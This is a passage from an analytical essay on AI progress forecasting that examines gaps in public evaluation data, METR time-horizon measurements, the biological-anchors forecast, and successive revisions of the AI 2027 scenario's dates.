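That makes the choice of warning sign important, and two examples from Sarma and colleagues are hard to apply. The first is AI that can complete software projects that take several weeks by itself. If the latest doubling time holds, horizons on METR's tasks would reach two working weeks in January 2027. Horizons on requests from OpenAI's own researchers would take more than two years to get there, even if they doubled every five months. The second is AI automating more than half of AI research. Judging by Anthropic's code output, this had already happened by mid-2026, but only if nearly all the extra code was useful. A workable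 trigger would have to specify the tasks, the required success rate and who measures it.

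## Testing the evidence and the forecasts against the record

Plans that wait for a warning sign and plans built around a forecast date both depend on public measurements of AI systems. Outsiders can check whether those measurements are complete enough to support the forecasts. They can also check how earlier forecasts of this kind have turned out, since one of the best known was made in 2020.

### What the public data contain

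Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found the data could not support the planned analysis, and audited the data instead. The audit stops at 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with weights that anyone can download.

A forecasting model that relates training compute to time horizons needs systems with both measurements. Only seven of the 62 have them:

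| | Both | Compute estimate only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Every closed system from 2026 in the sample lacks a compute estimate, so a line fitted to the seven complete records describes an earlier period. The figures are not missing at random, because whether a developer publishes them depends on its business and on the date.

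It would be easier to fill in more of the table by measuring the horizons of open-weight systems. If METR measured ten of them, the number of complete records would rise from 7 to 17. Costa recommends something similar, a fixed panel of open systems that testers rerun whenever a test changes. Open systems trail the leading closed ones, so the panel would be better evidence of how compute relates to ability than of where the frontier is.

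A forecaster can plot time horizons against release dates without data on compute, and Costa accepts that such a forecast may be useful. But they can't use it to predict what would happen if growth in compute slowed.

Most of the numbers also come from one place. The record contains 71 quantitative results, and METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplies 52 of them, or 73%. Costa expresses this concentration as

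effective number of sources = 1 / (share₁² + share₂² + …)

Ten equally large sources would give 10. METR's share contributes 0.536 to the sum and the other 15 sources together add 0.006, so the result is 1 / 0.542, or 1.85.

This way of counting probably exaggerates METR's dominance, because its 52 results are two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 systems that have them. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58% and raise the effective number of sources to about 2.9. However, the formula measures only how evenly the results are spread across sources, so two equally large sources that used the same tasks would count as two, even though any error in those tasks would affect both.

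Costa's sample favours systems that have the records needed for the original analysis, and it omits four earlier releases that Costa lists. A sample built around benchmark scores would presumably have depended less on METR. The percentages therefore describe this record and can't be applied to AI evaluation as a whole. Developers' private records may be much fuller.

### Joining an old test to a new one

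METR replaced its first task set, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1 in January 2026. To see how the change affected the scale, Costa took the seven systems measured on both and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old horizon)

If *b* is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. Costa estimates *b* at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, each doubling on the old scale counts as about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Two systems whose horizons differed 16-fold on the old scale would differ 28-fold on the new one, and progress would look about 20% faster only because the scale had changed.

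METR's own recalculation also supports this for recent systems. Switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a factor of 1.26 for systems released since 2023 and 1.22 for those released since 2024. But the doubling time since 2019 didn't change, so the stretch may not apply to the short horizons of the oldest systems.

Seven systems are too few to measure the stretch precisely. The interval extends about 0.18 on either side of the estimate. If the true slope were 1.10, a typical interval would run from 0.92 to 1.28. That range includes 1, so an analyst would probably conclude that the scale had not changed. Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if it is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems with the same scatter, or fewer if they covered a wider range of ability.

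A 10% distortion would have a modest effect on most forecasts. For example, seven doublings at four months each take 28 months, and 10% faster growth would shorten this to about 25.5 months. The true stretch could be larger than Costa's estimate, because the method treats the old horizons as exact, and random errors in them tend to flatten the fitted line.

The conclusion can also depend on the scale an analyst uses for the scores. Costa compared six systems' results on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with different answer options. The slope is 0.98 with scores in log odds, 1.31 with percentages, and 1.98 with logarithms. From the same 12 numbers, an analyst could conclude that the new test preserves the old scale or that it doubles every gap. Log odds suit percentages better because they allow for the limits at 0% and 100%. Even so, the slope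 of 0.98 is poor evidence that the scale stayed the same, since a comparison of only six systems could easily miss a real change.

### Four tests for a proxy

Costa suggests five questions to ask before trusting a forecast:

1. Does the forecaster define exactly what the forecast is about?
2. Do enough systems have measurements of both the predictor and the outcome?
3. Has someone linked successive versions of each benchmark, or just joined the results end to end?
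4. Does the record include the prompts, tools, graders and computing budget behind each score?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for results that share a source or that nobody has replicated?

These questions concern a whole forecast. Someone deciding whether to trust a single proxy can reduce them to three tests: whether it measures what it is meant to measure, whether its link to that capability holds on new systems, and whether an independent proxy gives a similar result. A useful fourth test is whether developers have started to optimise for the proxy. METR's time horizon is a good example because many forecasters use it to estimate when AI could take over a company's coding.

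Time horizons measure only part of what they are meant to measure, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and leave out much of what makes real work messy. The growth rate of horizons is also more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its task times, raises AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error of that size matters to a forecaster who thinks a horizon of one working month is enough for full automation, but the choice between a working month and a working year as the threshold matters more.

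To test the link, a forecaster fits it to existing systems, records predictions for the next ones and waits for the results. Donahue successfully predicted a 16-hour time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview a month before METR measured one of at least 16 hours, but this tested a link between two sets of test scores. The link from time horizons to automated coding remains untested because no company has automated coding yet. The closest available outcome is how often agents complete requests from OpenAI's own researchers. If the link were stable, the horizons implied by those results would have grown as fast as METR's, but they have grown more slowly. This is only weak evidence that the link is unstable, because OpenAI's mix of tasks may have changed.

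An independent proxy should use different tasks, graders and people. Epoch AI's general and maths indices also show acceleration, but they share many AI systems with METR's data. OpenAI's success rates are more independent, since METR had no part in choosing or grading the tasks. They support the claim that agents improved quickly in 2026, but they don't confirm the exact pace. Spending on agents is another possible proxy. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at public prices, 62% more than in September, but researchers who don't pay those prices themselves have little reason to stop when an agent is no longer worth the cost.

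Developers probably can't train on most of METR's tasks, because METR keeps them private. But they can train on similar tasks that a computer can mark, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Time horizons could then grow faster than AI systems' ability to do work that is hard to mark. METR could detect this with the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, but only after testing several generations of AI systems on them. The results so far show that a gap exists, but not whether it is widening.

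Time horizons are therefore fairly good evidence of how fast AI is improving at software tasks with checkable results, but much weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast based on *biological anchors*. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method and what went wrong. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. No comparison was clearly right, so Cotra took a weighted average. The next step was to project how fast the effective compute available for training would grow, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. At a constant growth rate, the wait would be

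years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, which now looks much too late to most people in the field. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's projections with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, because training compute grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms multiplied its effect by three. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but left out the trend towards longer training runs. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by only about 30% a year.

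A hypothetical threshold shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced system in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose human-level AI needed a trillion times as much effective compute, and training compute grew 3.6-fold a year. AI would reach the threshold in 2038 if algorithms improved by 30% a year, and in 2032 if they improved threefold a year. A date of 2053 would require total growth to average only 2.3-fold a year, so smaller errors must have contributed too. According to Astral Codex Ten, these errors all happened to make the date later.

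Cotra estimated algorithmic progress mainly from one proxy, Hernandez and Brown's measurements of the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 1.7-fold a year. Cotra expected slower progress towards human-level AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for an AI system that nobody has built yet. The concern was reasonable, but Cotra should have adjusted the rate upwards, not downwards. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had already found most of the savings on AlexNet's task because it was easy, while much more room for improvement remained at the frontier. Cotra had warned that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the forecast.

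Scott Alexander concludes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the framework was sound and the growth rates were wrong. The claim about growth rates is well supported, though the threefold figure for algorithms is only one of several estimates. It is harder to establish that the framework was sound. Progress since 2020 has depended heavily on compute, as Cotra expected, but nobody can check the estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs until such a system exists. Errors in the growth rates may simply have been the first to become visible. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of this style of forecasting.

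In 2023, Tom Davidson published a revised version in which AI could speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson's projections also had effective compute growing too slowly, so although the revision improved the equations, it kept the largest input error. AI had barely begun to speed up research when progress ran ahead of the original forecast, so the feedback loop Davidson added can't explain why it did. Better estimates of existing trends would have helped more than the extra equations.

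### Scoring *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might progress from mid-2025 to superintelligence in late 2027, and included enough numbers for people to score the scenario later. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project scored its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It divided actual progress by predicted progress for each quantity, so 100% means progress is on schedule. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute. To keep these from dominating the result, the project averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%, or roughly 65% overall. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

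To turn a score into a date, the project stretches the scenario's calendar:

actual months since April 2025 = months in the scenario ÷ pace

In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. This stage begins in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario starts. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. At 84%, it would begin in May 2027, so the choice of average moves the date by seven months. At 65%, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, or in mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

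*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check of the scenario's earliest predictions, found that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario was then about five months old, so a one-month delay means events moved at roughly 80% of the predicted pace. These were also the easiest predictions to get right.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The most relevant measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Company revenue, which is closer to practical usefulness, was at 80%, and according to a reply to the post, it has since overtaken the prediction. The objection is a good one because a scenario about automated research could score well on everything else and still be wrong about its main subject.

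In August the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come about because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped several older predictions and re-estimated others. The update also explains part of the low score for research speed-up. The project had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began, so the real world started further behind than the scenario assumed.

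By November this measure had gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Research speed-up can't be observed directly, so its score compares a prediction with another estimate. A large change in the score can come from faster progress or from a change in how people estimate the speed-up.

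Kokotajlo's record is weaker on politics and culture than on technical trends. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, AI agents, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. A good record on technical trends therefore helps little in judging whether governments will let those trends continue.

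### The AI Futures Project's successive dates

The project has revised its forecasts several times in a year. These are its two longest-serving forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The model released with the December forecasts, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. The biggest reason was that it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. If METR's November estimate is right, that assumption was too pessimistic. A later change to the assumed speedup did the most to shorten the forecast.

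In April the AI Futures Project cited several new AI systems with long time horizons and the rapid growth of coding agents. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because horizons grow faster on METR's new task set than on the old one. As a rough estimate, dividing 5.5 months by Costa's slope of 1.206 gives 4.6, so the switch of task sets alone could explain about 60% of the cut. Because Costa had only seven systems, the interval around the slope is wide enough that the switch could explain anything from almost none of the cut to all of it. The new task set may well be more accurate, in which case the revision corrected an old error, but the part of the revision due to the switch was not a response to AI improving faster.

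The largest shift came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, in a post subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of this by the end of 2028. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to Mowshowitz, so it moved about three years earlier in less than three months. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the post might contain modelling errors.

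### Do the swings show responsiveness or weak constraint?

Large revisions can be reasonable. A forecaster might give a 20% chance to a fast future and 80% to a slow one. If METR then publishes a finding that had a 50% chance of appearing in the fast future and a 4% chance in the slow one, the forecaster should raise the probability of the fast future to 76%. The project has also revised its dates in both directions, which is some evidence that its forecasters aren't just looking for reasons to expect AI sooner.

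But the size of the revision depends on how surprising the finding would be if progress were slow. If the finding had a 20% chance of appearing in the slow future, the probability of the fast future would rise only to 38%. Outsiders can't easily judge that chance because METR's report is redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, also called for far more concrete evidence.

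Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are moving too fast. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts, partly because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

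This possibility changes the estimate less than it may seem to, because METR attributes about 80% of a doubling in pace to AI, which already leaves a factor of 1.2 for all other causes. Tadepalli suspects that experimental compute mattered as much as AI. If so, each would have contributed a factor of about 1.41, and on the same assumptions, experimental compute would have had to reach about three times its trend level. That is possible at a fast-growing company, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the figure. The split also depends on how AI's contribution is defined, since some people would include the gains from extra compute if AI made that compute worth buying.

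Tadepalli's other main argument is that AI helps researchers less than claimed. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI systems, and he doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. However, he says the alternative in the survey was the older GPT-5.2, so 1.3 is the gain over an earlier AI system, not over having no AI. The survey also covers OpenAI rather than Anthropic. It is a good reason to distrust staff reports of sevenfold or twelvefold gains, but it is weaker evidence against METR's estimate,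 which rests mainly on test scores.

People who accept METR's findings can still disagree about what follows from them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) strongly revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research. He only moderately revised his view of whether progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute could slow it later. Tadepalli agrees that the report is evidence about automated research, but says it doesn't show whether AI could then master fields where data are hard to collect. The new evidence therefore bears more directly on the project's 2027 date for the Superhuman AI Researcher than on its odds for all white-collar work.

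Mowshowitz thinks the shorter forecasts are broadly right, but that forecasters should have made these revisions months earlier, when the companies were already describing faster progress. He also asks whether forecasters are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on a graph of Anthropic's index. If so, a few test results can move their dates by years, and errors in those results may move them just as much.

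Forecasters who use all their evidence can't predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would already have made it. In April, August and November, the project moved its dates earlier. Three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

A forecast that changes without new evidence is a clearer sign that the evidence only weakly constrains it. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster placed his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then moved them after thinking more carefully. He admitted that his views weren't very stable. The December revision also came mostly from a change in modelling. The April and November revisions came mainly from faster progress than the forecasters had expected, although part of the April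 one may have come from a change of test. The forecasters therefore do respond to evidence, but it leaves enough room for judgement that changing one assumption can move a date by years.

The latest forecast will be easier to check than Cotra's was, since 2027 ends in just over a year. But it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments do, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong. The forecasters could avoid this problem by stating now how fast they expect test scores and research output to rise until then, and how much a slowdown would change those figures. Costa similarly asks forecasters to commit to a scoring procedure before the results come in.
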